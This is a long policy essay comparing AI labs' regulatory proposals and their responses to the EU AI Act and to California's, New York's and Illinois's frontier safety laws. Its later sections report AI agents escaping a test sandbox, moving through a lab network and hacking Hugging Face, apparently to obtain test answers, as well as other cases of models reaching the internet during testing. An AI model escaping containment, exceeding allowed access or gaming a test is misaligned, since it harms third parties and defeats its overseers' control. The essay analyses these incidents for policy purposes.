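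### When a standard becomes a ceiling

A minimum standard becomes a ceiling when firms that could exceed it have no reason to. King and Lenox describe how this can happen. After an accident, a company that followed an industry code can say it followed accepted practice, so the code works like insurance. A common code can also be a "smoke screen" that hides the difference between careful and careless firms. A firm that does more than the code requires then bears the extra cost and gets little credit for it.

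Basel failed in a different way, because banks could raise their official capital ratios without becoming safer. The formula ignored most differences between one corporate loan and another. Average capital stayed well above the 8% minimum, so most banks did not treat the minimum as a ceiling.

INPO's grades reduce both problems. A utility graded 2 can still lower its premiums and gain standing among its peers by earning a 1, and inspectors can penalize a risk that no rule covers. However, discretion needs a strong regulator. Ward reports that by the time Basel was due for revision, most experts wanted supervisors to rely less on fixed rules and more on judging each bank's own risk management. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the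 housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

AI rules that rely on a number could repeat Basel's mistake. A lab near California's threshold of 10^26 operations could train with slightly less computing power and improve the model by other means. Under the fixed safety shares in some of Gan's models, labs could relabel ordinary product work as safety research. A fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities would give labs a reason to train models to pass them. Regulators can revise the number or the tests, but each revision makes the rule less predictable, so a standard that keeps working may require some uncertainty about its content.

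### How far the comparisons reach AI

These standards worked slowly. DuPont's first new refrigerants came about five years after its change of policy, and banks had four and a half years to comply with Basel. INPO inspections are two years apart, which is longer than the whole 18-month takeoff in Gan's scenario. Carmakers could also miss a deadline without making the problem permanent, since a late catalytic converter meant a few more years of smog. In AI, several generations of models could be released during a delay of that length.

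Another weakness in the analogy is that AI risk is harder to measure. Inspectors can test a car's exhaust and governments can count tonnes of CFCs, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The Basel banking rules are the closest match, because regulators also had to estimate the risk of rare, large losses in advance. They had decades of loan records to work from and still set risk weights that banks could exploit.

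Much of INPO's strength came from nuclear operators' shared fear that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Barnett and King, citing Rees's history, quote its founding chairman as saying after Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Such fears often seem justified. Barnett and King also cite share-price research in which a recall by Ford or Chrysler cost General Motors more than it cost the company that issued it.

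AI labs may be hostages of one another in the same sense. The federal interventions of summer 2026, for instance, soon reached OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition among nuclear utilities, so a utility that slowed down for safety had little fear of losing customers to another. A lab does have that fear, and it might even gain customers from a rival's accident. Labs also have more secrets to protect. According to the oil spill report, oil companies would probably be less willing than nuclear utilities to admit inspectors from competing firms, because their technology was less uniform. A lab would probably be even more reluctant to show a competitor its unreleased models.

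New companies are entering the nuclear industry, and it is unclear how many will accept its self-regulation. Camacho reports that, of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said that they might join later, and an adviser to one said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* announced a 38% cut in baseline inspection hours, partly because existing plants had performed so well. If the start-ups stay out, the older utilities could be harmed by an accident at a company they never had the chance to inspect, just as a careful AI lab already could be if a rival is not bound by safety standards.

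## What labs and their critics say they want

Between June and October 2026, the leaders of five large AI companies described how they would like governments to oversee frontier models. They disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a release, and their proposals would give labs certainty about different things.

### Five proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a federal agency that could penalize developers for skipping safety tests, and some way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It offers legislators a range of powers for the agency, which might fine a developer, bar its next models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Legislators could also start with something lighter. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more definite in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.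 He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to block or reverse unsafe releases.

OpenAI asks for "regulatory certainty" in its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing federal testing body. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend fixes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI leaves unclear what should happen if an evaluation finds a model too dangerous to release.

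Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Before releasing a materially new model, a lab would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg opposes a fixed review before release. He proposes that labs instead give the government unfinished versions of their models during training and provide engineers to help find and patch security flaws. Meta's independent directors would approve the company's safety criteria and check each release against them.

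Microsoft's most detailed plan dates from 2023. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company proposed a new regulator to license both AI models and the data centres that train them. In October 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for mandatory incident reports, emergency brakes and government-led evaluation before release, according to *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith* (Mills, 2026).

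| Company | Who would set the rules | Could government block a release? | Audits | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Congress and a federal agency | Yes, under some options | Outside evaluator reviews the lab's risk reports | Stays, unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's plan |
| OpenAI | Congress, with standards from CAISI | No | Annual compliance audit, plus periodic technical assessments | Federal law overrides it on frontier safety |
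| Google | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | No explicit power | Annual, at first only on procedure | Federal lead on national security, no explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft | Government regulator | Yes, under its 2023 licensing plan | Government-led evaluation before release | No clear position |
| Meta | Each lab's board, working with government | No | None proposed | Not addressed |

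### What each proposal would make certain

OpenAI's plan would give labs the most certainty about timing. A lab would know the date by which it could release a model, even if the reviewers had not finished. This could weaken the review just when labs are moving fastest. If CAISI could finish only four evaluations within the legal time limit and labs submitted six models at once, two could reach the public without an evaluation.

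The plan is much less specific about which models it covers, because OpenAI gives no threshold for "the most capable frontier models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that policymakers would still have to build most of what the system needs to work.

The rules Anthropic proposes would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The agency would review these criteria at least annually, and Anthropic expects that a test of capabilities may eventually be needed too.

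Anthropic leaves enforcement more open, but one of its options would make the agency easier to predict. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the danger. This would protect labs from arbitrary decisions, but the agency could not intervene if it noticed a danger that a lab and its evaluator had both overlooked.

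Google would start with California's threshold of 10^26 operations and promptly replace it with a measure of dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much labs would have to do. Google compares FARO to private regulators that enforce binding rules, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, by Google's president of global affairs (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary.

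Meta and Microsoft want nearly opposite things. Zuckerberg thinks close cooperation would work better than a "rigid process and review timeline" for every model. Smith told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, that "without rules, businesses can't plan". He was talking about that summer's federal interventions. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI went through two different processes within weeks of each other, and that officials published no standard for either. Meta's flexible approach could produce more such episodes, since officials would decide case by case how much time each model needed.

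None of the five plans would let an American lab know what its Chinese rivals will do. Google hopes other governments will recognize FARO's approvals. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. Until such a treaty exists, the plans would do little to reassure a lab that fears a foreign rival not bound by the rules.

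### Would binding rules let labs slow down?

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that commercial incentives can produce "a race to the bottom" on safety. The case for binding rules is that a careful lab would fall less far behind its rivals. For instance, a lab that found a serious problem could delay its model with more confidence that a rival with the same problem would have to delay too.

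Most of the penalties Anthropic proposes apply to models that a lab has released or wants to release. A lab whose release was blocked could keep training a more capable successor. The proposal would partly address this by requiring risk reports to cover substantially riskier models that a lab uses only internally, and by making automated AI research one of the four risks that labs must test for. It would therefore set minimum safety standards and provide more visibility into labs' work, but it would not limit how fast they develop new models.

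### Would one national law free investment?

OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on frontier safety once Congress has passed a comprehensive framework. A lab could then prepare one set of reports and pay for one audit, whereas every additional state law brings new definitions and deadlines. Staff could test models instead of reconciling these laws. A federal statute would also be harder to reverse than an executive order, so a lab could plan further ahead.

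The immediate savings may be small, though. OpenAI argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share common requirements and show a "meaningful consensus". If so, a lab that complies with one already does most of what the others require. Labs would benefit more from protection against stricter state laws in the future, which would limit how strict the rules could become as well as make them more predictable.

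Big technology companies tripled their spending on AI infrastructure while state laws multiplied, so the patchwork of laws is probably not holding back much investment by the largest labs. A smaller company with few lawyers might gain more from a single law. But it may also fall below the state laws' thresholds, in which case a single law would save it little.

Anthropic's proposal would let Congress override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, following the federal rules would not make a lab immune from state lawsuits. The proposal offers labs less certainty than OpenAI's plan, and gives Congress a reason not to pass a weak law just to override the states.

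### What does a month's delay cost?

Zuckerberg argues that a policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. He writes that companies copy innovations within months and customers want the best model available, so even a two-month advantage is extremely valuable. The Cato Institute (2026) contrasts his plan with one that would let the federal government screen models for up to a month. Early access might also be better for security, because officials who saw a model halfway through training could start fixing vulnerable software sooner than if they saw only the finished product.

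The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is only four to eight months. If that's right, a month is a large part of it. But if a lab kept training its next model during each month-long review, every release would arrive just one month later than it otherwise would have, however many models were reviewed. The delays would add up only if the lab needed revenue or user data from one model before it could start on the next.

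Fast copying also weakens the argument, because a delay would hold back any foreign labs that learn from American models after release. Zuckerberg's concern is stronger where customers switch to a foreign model during the wait and don't come back.

He also concedes that American labs may sometimes be far enough ahead that taking more time to reduce new risks would be safer. His objection is therefore to a fixed waiting period, and a rule could partly address it by tying the length of a review to the level of danger found in early tests.

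### Can labs slow down without a law?

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that labs can slow down without waiting for a law. A lab controls its own research budget and release dates. It can act in days, whereas Amodei complains that Congress may take several years, long enough for AI to change beyond recognition. A chief executive who thinks the next model is dangerous has a responsibility not to release it, whatever the law allows.

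This argument is convincing for precautions that barely weaken a lab's competitive position. Anthropic, for example, has promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its own employees, without waiting for its rivals. The argument is weaker for slowing research, because competitors may slow down only partially, as they did in Gan's model. A lab can reasonably say that it would slow down under a common rule and still decline to do so alone, but that doesn't excuse skipping tests it could run without losing much ground.

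### Who should write the rules?

Labs know more about frontier models than anyone else, so they have a claim to help write the rules. Their critics reply that this is why outsiders need the final say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. He notes that the company was preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

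Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators may not be independent of the labs. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job at the lab. If the lab's own backers matched the lab's salary, the evaluator would have a different reason not to offend the lab.

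The framework that Anthropic published in June addresses some of these concerns. It includes waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs at labs, a common fund to pay them, and random assignment to stop labs from choosing the most lenient. It also provides for a government agency, so Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. But these safeguards are only suggestions for a future law, and in the meantime labs can dismiss the evaluators they invite.

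On 16 September 2026, twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories were willing to accept some loss of certainty for labs in exchange for stricter rules, since a lab would never know when a state might add a requirement.

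The letter and Anthropic's framework are close on audits and state law but differ more on who decides what is safe enough. Anthropic would have each developer write its own safety framework, and evaluators would then judge the remaining risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in a separate proposal, would allow private evaluators only if the government could always step in when they failed.

In the near term, the auditors Google proposes would check only whether a lab had followed its own framework. A lab with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies.

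### Would the rules burden smaller rivals?

Cohere, a much smaller Canadian developer, is one of several competitors that have objected to the large labs' proposals, in a post on who gets to define the rules for AI. Karpf suspects that Anthropic in particular wants the government to require what the company already does. If he is right, the rule would cost Anthropic almost nothing, but its rivals would have to pay to comply. Product standards have much the same effect in Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs.

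The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small companies. Under Anthropic's plan, a startup that earned $100 million from AI and spent $400 million on research would have no duties, however large its models were. But a challenger with no revenue and a research budget just over $1 billion would have the same duties as the biggest labs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 2% of the challenger's budget, compared with 0.1% of a $20 billion budget. That would put the challenger at a disadvantage, but would hardly be enough by itself to keep it out of the market.

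The charge applies more strongly to Google's plan. Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member of FARO, whatever its revenue. Industry representatives would sit on FARO's board and help set standards for companies that had not yet entered the market. Independent directors and a federal veto would limit their influence, but large labs could still shape details that a busy federal agency did not examine.

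Thresholds also do little for developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can restrict access when a regulator tells it to, but a company that has published the weights can't recall the copies. An open-source developer above the threshold would therefore be unable to undo a violation after release, and might decide not to publish at all. That might be the right outcome for a very dangerous model, but it would also favour labs that keep their models private.

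Exemptions also have a drawback, because the covered labs may worry that a startup below the threshold will catch up while they test. Legislators could reduce this problem by paying for small developers' evaluations instead of exempting them. Anthropic similarly suggests paying for evaluations with government money or a common industry fund, but its aim is to keep evaluators independent, and it doesn't promise small developers any relief.

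CSIS found that the state measures that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. One would expect this outcome if large labs had captured the process, but also if legislators didn't know enough to go beyond what labs already did, or if they settled for what could pass.

### Which statements cost something

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker. It reveals little, because a company that didn't mean it would say the same thing. Smith's call for global rules is close to cheap talk, since no international body is about to regulate Microsoft. A lab also risks little by promising to accept strict regulation while Congress seems unlikely to pass it.

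A commitment is more informative if an insincere company would avoid it. By promising to admit evaluators, Anthropic gives up some secrecy and some control over bad news, though it can end the arrangement. Meta's board will be able to approve safety criteria, but Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors may find it hard to overrule him on an important release.

A lab's conduct under pressure is better evidence of what it wants than its statements, though it can be hard to interpret. Anthropic published its framework on 10 June 2026, two days before the government's export control directive against Mythos and Fable. According to Smith, officials used export controls to force Fable off the market after Anthropic refused their request to withdraw it. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but it resisted when the government tried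 to block one of its own. Its position may still be consistent, because its framework would limit that power to defined violations and let developers challenge a decision in court. But a lab that expected to lose money would also have had reason to refuse.

Anthropic's and Meta's political spending matches their stated positions. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and in his June essay Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals. Platformer describes Meta's lobbying against state AI rules as aggressive, which fits Zuckerberg's dislike of anything that slows American labs.

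Political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are hard to reconcile with the company's proposals. He was among the backers who gave more than $100 million to start Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, in 2025. The fund set out to defeat Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI's blueprint now recommends as part of the basis for federal law. Brockman's donations are his own, and someone can favour a national version of a law while opposing the state version. Still, the donations are a reason to give more weight to OpenAI's proposal to override the states than to its praise for what the states have done.

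A company's spending shows that it wants a rule, but not whether it hopes to make the race safer or to hold back its competitors. None of the five companies has said how much more it would invest, or how much longer it would test, if its preferred rules became law. If a lab published such a commitment in advance, outsiders could check whether it followed through.

### Regulation and safety staff

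Regulation could also give safety teams more power inside a lab. A safety team that wants another month of testing has to persuade colleagues who want to launch. A legal duty gives the team an argument that doesn't depend on those colleagues sharing its fears, and the argument is easier to make when the duty has a date and a penalty.

The survey by Lee and colleagues offers some support for this, since reading about regulation made managers rate safety as more important. But those managers worked in industries that mostly use AI built by others, so their answers may not apply to labs.

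Some of the proposed rules would help safety staff more directly. Anthropic's proposal would require each lab to name an executive responsible for its safety framework and to certify every year that it had complied, with penalties for material misrepresentation. That executive would have a personal reason to listen to the safety team. Anthropic and OpenAI also both propose protecting employees from retaliation for reporting serious risks.

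A badly timed rule could hinder safety work. Amodei explains that Anthropic at first favoured only transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. Stricter rules might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the real dangers. A safety team that had to meet such requirements would have less time to test models, and the influence it gained would be over paperwork.

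## How labs responded to the first binding AI rules

Labs' behavior under binding rules is better evidence than their statements about future ones. China's rules on generative AI took effect in 2023, the European Union's duties on general-purpose models in 2025, and California's SB 53 in 2026. In China, companies released finished chatbots within weeks. In Europe and California, the visible response was mostly paperwork until July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company.

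### Europe's duties and its voluntary code

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice, which explains how to meet them, appeared only about three weeks earlier, so labs learned the details late. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop it. Enforcement would start in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones, which gave labs at least a year to practise complying before anyone could fine them.

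A lab that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a lab that doesn't sign must show this another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing therefore gave labs more certainty about their legal duties without changing those duties.

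Most frontier labs signed the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected to the code's copyright provisions in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

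That may be because the safety chapter required little that was new. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found the chapter had much in common with the frameworks companies had already published. The main addition is probably outside evaluation, which the code requires unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the lab can't find qualified experts. Counting how often signatories used these two exceptions would show whether the code changed how they test.

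Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint, about strictness, probably mattered more. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, and signing was the surest way to show compliance, so a company that cared most about certainty would have been more likely to sign.

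The major Chinese developers haven't signed either. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that haven't signed. The Act still binds them if they offer their models in Europe, but it doesn't slow them in China.

### Releases before and after the European deadline

Models already on the European market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, both just too late to qualify, even though the extra time in theory gives labs a reason to release early.

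The exemption gave both labs little reason to rush a release. Fines for new models could not begin until August 2026, so releasing a few days earlier would have protected a model only during the following year. Both labs could expect to have replaced the model before the fines began.

Both models were available in Europe from the start, so the new duties did not visibly delay them. Companies had held back AI products from Europe earlier, but mostly because of other laws. Questions about data protection delayed Google's Bard chatbot, which opened to EU users in July 2023, two months after it launched in about 180 other countries. A year later, Meta said it would withhold its next Llama models, which could process images as well as text, from Europe because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main concern was also data protection law.

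These cases suggest that unclear rules can delay a product in one market. They don't show that such rules slow the race, because Google and Meta kept developing the same models and releasing them elsewhere while European customers waited.

The EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems a few days before they were due to apply, but it began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. The second deadline mattered more to frontier labs, and any lab that had expected both to slip would have been unprepared for it.

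Labs' spending on AI capabilities doesn't clearly show any effect from the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes its strictest duties on models trained with computing power above a set threshold, but it doesn't limit how much a lab may use. Labs also train models for a worldwide market, so their total spending can't show how much they would have spent without the Act.

### The first European enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a lab with annual sales of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million. The chance of such a fine is harder to judge. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

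Mätzler, a lawyer for AI developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

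In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic also found that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

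The Commission's warnings sharpened in September, when its spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office's questions to advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how their models are used. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January.

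It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, and lawyers quoted in October argued that this exemption includes testing. But Stanciuc notes that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

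This matters for the race because labs make most of their progress before release. If the exemption covers testing, the Act will mainly govern finished products, and labs could run risky experiments at full speed. If it doesn't, the Commission could demand precautions that slow research. Labs will not know which reading applies until the Commission or a court decides, more than a year after the duties took effect.

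OpenAI and Anthropic became the first targets even though both had signed the code. They were also the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, so other labs may conclude that silence is safer. A duty to report every escape would reduce the incentive to stay silent, provided that the penalty for hiding an escape outweighed the harm to the lab from admitting it.

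OpenAI improved its safety practice that summer. In a report on 26 August, it described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. The report came two days after the AI Office's first requests, but OpenAI had promised in July to give a fuller account. The hack is the more likely cause of these changes, although the prospect of enforcement may have added urgency.

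### What three American states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. They differ in some details that CSIS compares:

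| | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside evaluation | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but labs must disclose whether they used it | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but labs must disclose whether they used it | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required | Yes |

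California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation. New York removed the requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, while California's legislature added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before passing the bill. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) says that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's law.

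Much of what remained was already industry policy. Twenty leading AI companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to adopt safety frameworks, but labs did not always keep such promises. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B– in its tracker of compliance with the Seoul commitments and gave the other leading labs a C or worse. A separate index in 2025 found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. So even a law that only enforced existing promises could improve safety at the weaker labs.

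SB 53 sets numerical thresholds, but outsiders can't easily check which companies it binds because labs rarely disclose how much computing power they use. Using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, CSIS concludes that in practice the law would cover only xAI and OpenAI. Yet Anthropic published a framework for complying with it in December 2025.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists choices that California still faces, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort through incident reports. Some vagueness at the start was probably unavoidable, because the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. But SB 53 did not give labs certainty about their long-term duties.

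The state laws have had no obvious effect on when labs release models, since none requires approval. In the best-known case of restraint in the first half of 2026, Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to Mythos in April because of its hacking abilities, two months before the federal government intervened. The laws don't limit spending on capabilities either, so any effect on investment would have to come from the modest cost of compliance or from what labs expect the next law to require.

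### When a lab's own promise becomes law

SB 53 lets each large developer write the safety framework it must follow. The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk.

The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and that its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

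California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating. Under SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a successful coding model. Even if the Midas Project was right, the fine alone would hardly have justified a long delay, though a public finding that OpenAI had broken its commitments might have hurt the company more.

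The dispute shows a weakness in letting labs write their own rules. A lab knows what it meant by an unclear sentence and can rewrite it before the next release, so it has more certainty than anyone trying to hold it to account. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Such a law also gives labs a reason to promise less. Suppose a lab has promised to stop training any model that reaches a certain level of danger. Before the law, breaking that promise would have damaged only the lab's reputation. Under the law, the lab could also face a penalty, and it can avoid both by deleting the promise in advance.

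The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED. SB 53 may have contributed, but competition is at least as good an explanation. As rivals caught up, pausing would have put a lab at a greater disadvantage, whether or not the pause was legally binding.

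Labs can also separate their voluntary commitments from their legal obligations. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary safety policy, which it said could go further than the law required. This separation may keep lawyers from weakening ambitious promises, but it also means that a lab can publish more commitments without being legally bound by more of them.

### A hack below the reporting threshold

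The Hugging Face attack was a much bigger test of SB 53. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint.

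OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the hack. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED explains that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. California officials agreed that the hack fell below the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, though the research exemption might apply there.

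SB 53's reporting rule was clear in this case and let labs predict their duties correctly. It also left the state without a report of the kind of event the law's supporters wanted to learn about.

OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before development can continue. Two safety advocates told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have reached that level. If they were right, another part of SB 53 could have required OpenAI to stop development until it had the safeguards. This is the closest the law comes to limiting how fast labs develop models, and it depends on a threshold that the lab defined and on tests that the lab runs.

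California eventually acted under older laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety, as announced in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

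OpenAI objected that California's suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The penalties for unfair competition are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of the two OpenAI entities that Bonta sued, they would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. An order that restricted testing could slow OpenAI's research more than any fine under SB 53.

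No lab could have predicted this suit by reading SB 53. Even under a precise AI law, a lab can still be liable under vaguer laws that apply to every business, and those may matter more. The managers Lee and colleagues surveyed also became more cautious after being reminded of existing law.

California also began to replace its own light-touch approach, less than nine months after SB 53 took effect. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That month he signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent safety assessments, as described in the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s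 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps towards mandatory standards.

### The threat of federal preemption

State laws could also disappear. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money, and that the Federal Communications Commission look for state rules that interfere with its work. The executive order of December 2025 added the task force that challenges state laws in court and outlined possible limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. None of these measures cancels a state law, because only Congress or a court can do that.

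The risk of preemption still makes planning much harder for a lab. If a law has a 30% chance each year of being struck down or overridden, it has a 34% chance of surviving three years. A lab would then prefer precautions it can stop at short notice, such as reports by existing staff, over a large compliance department or a long contract with an auditor.

States kept passing AI laws despite the threat. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order, and Illinois later passed a law with a stricter rule on outside evaluation. The large labs did not openly stop complying. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

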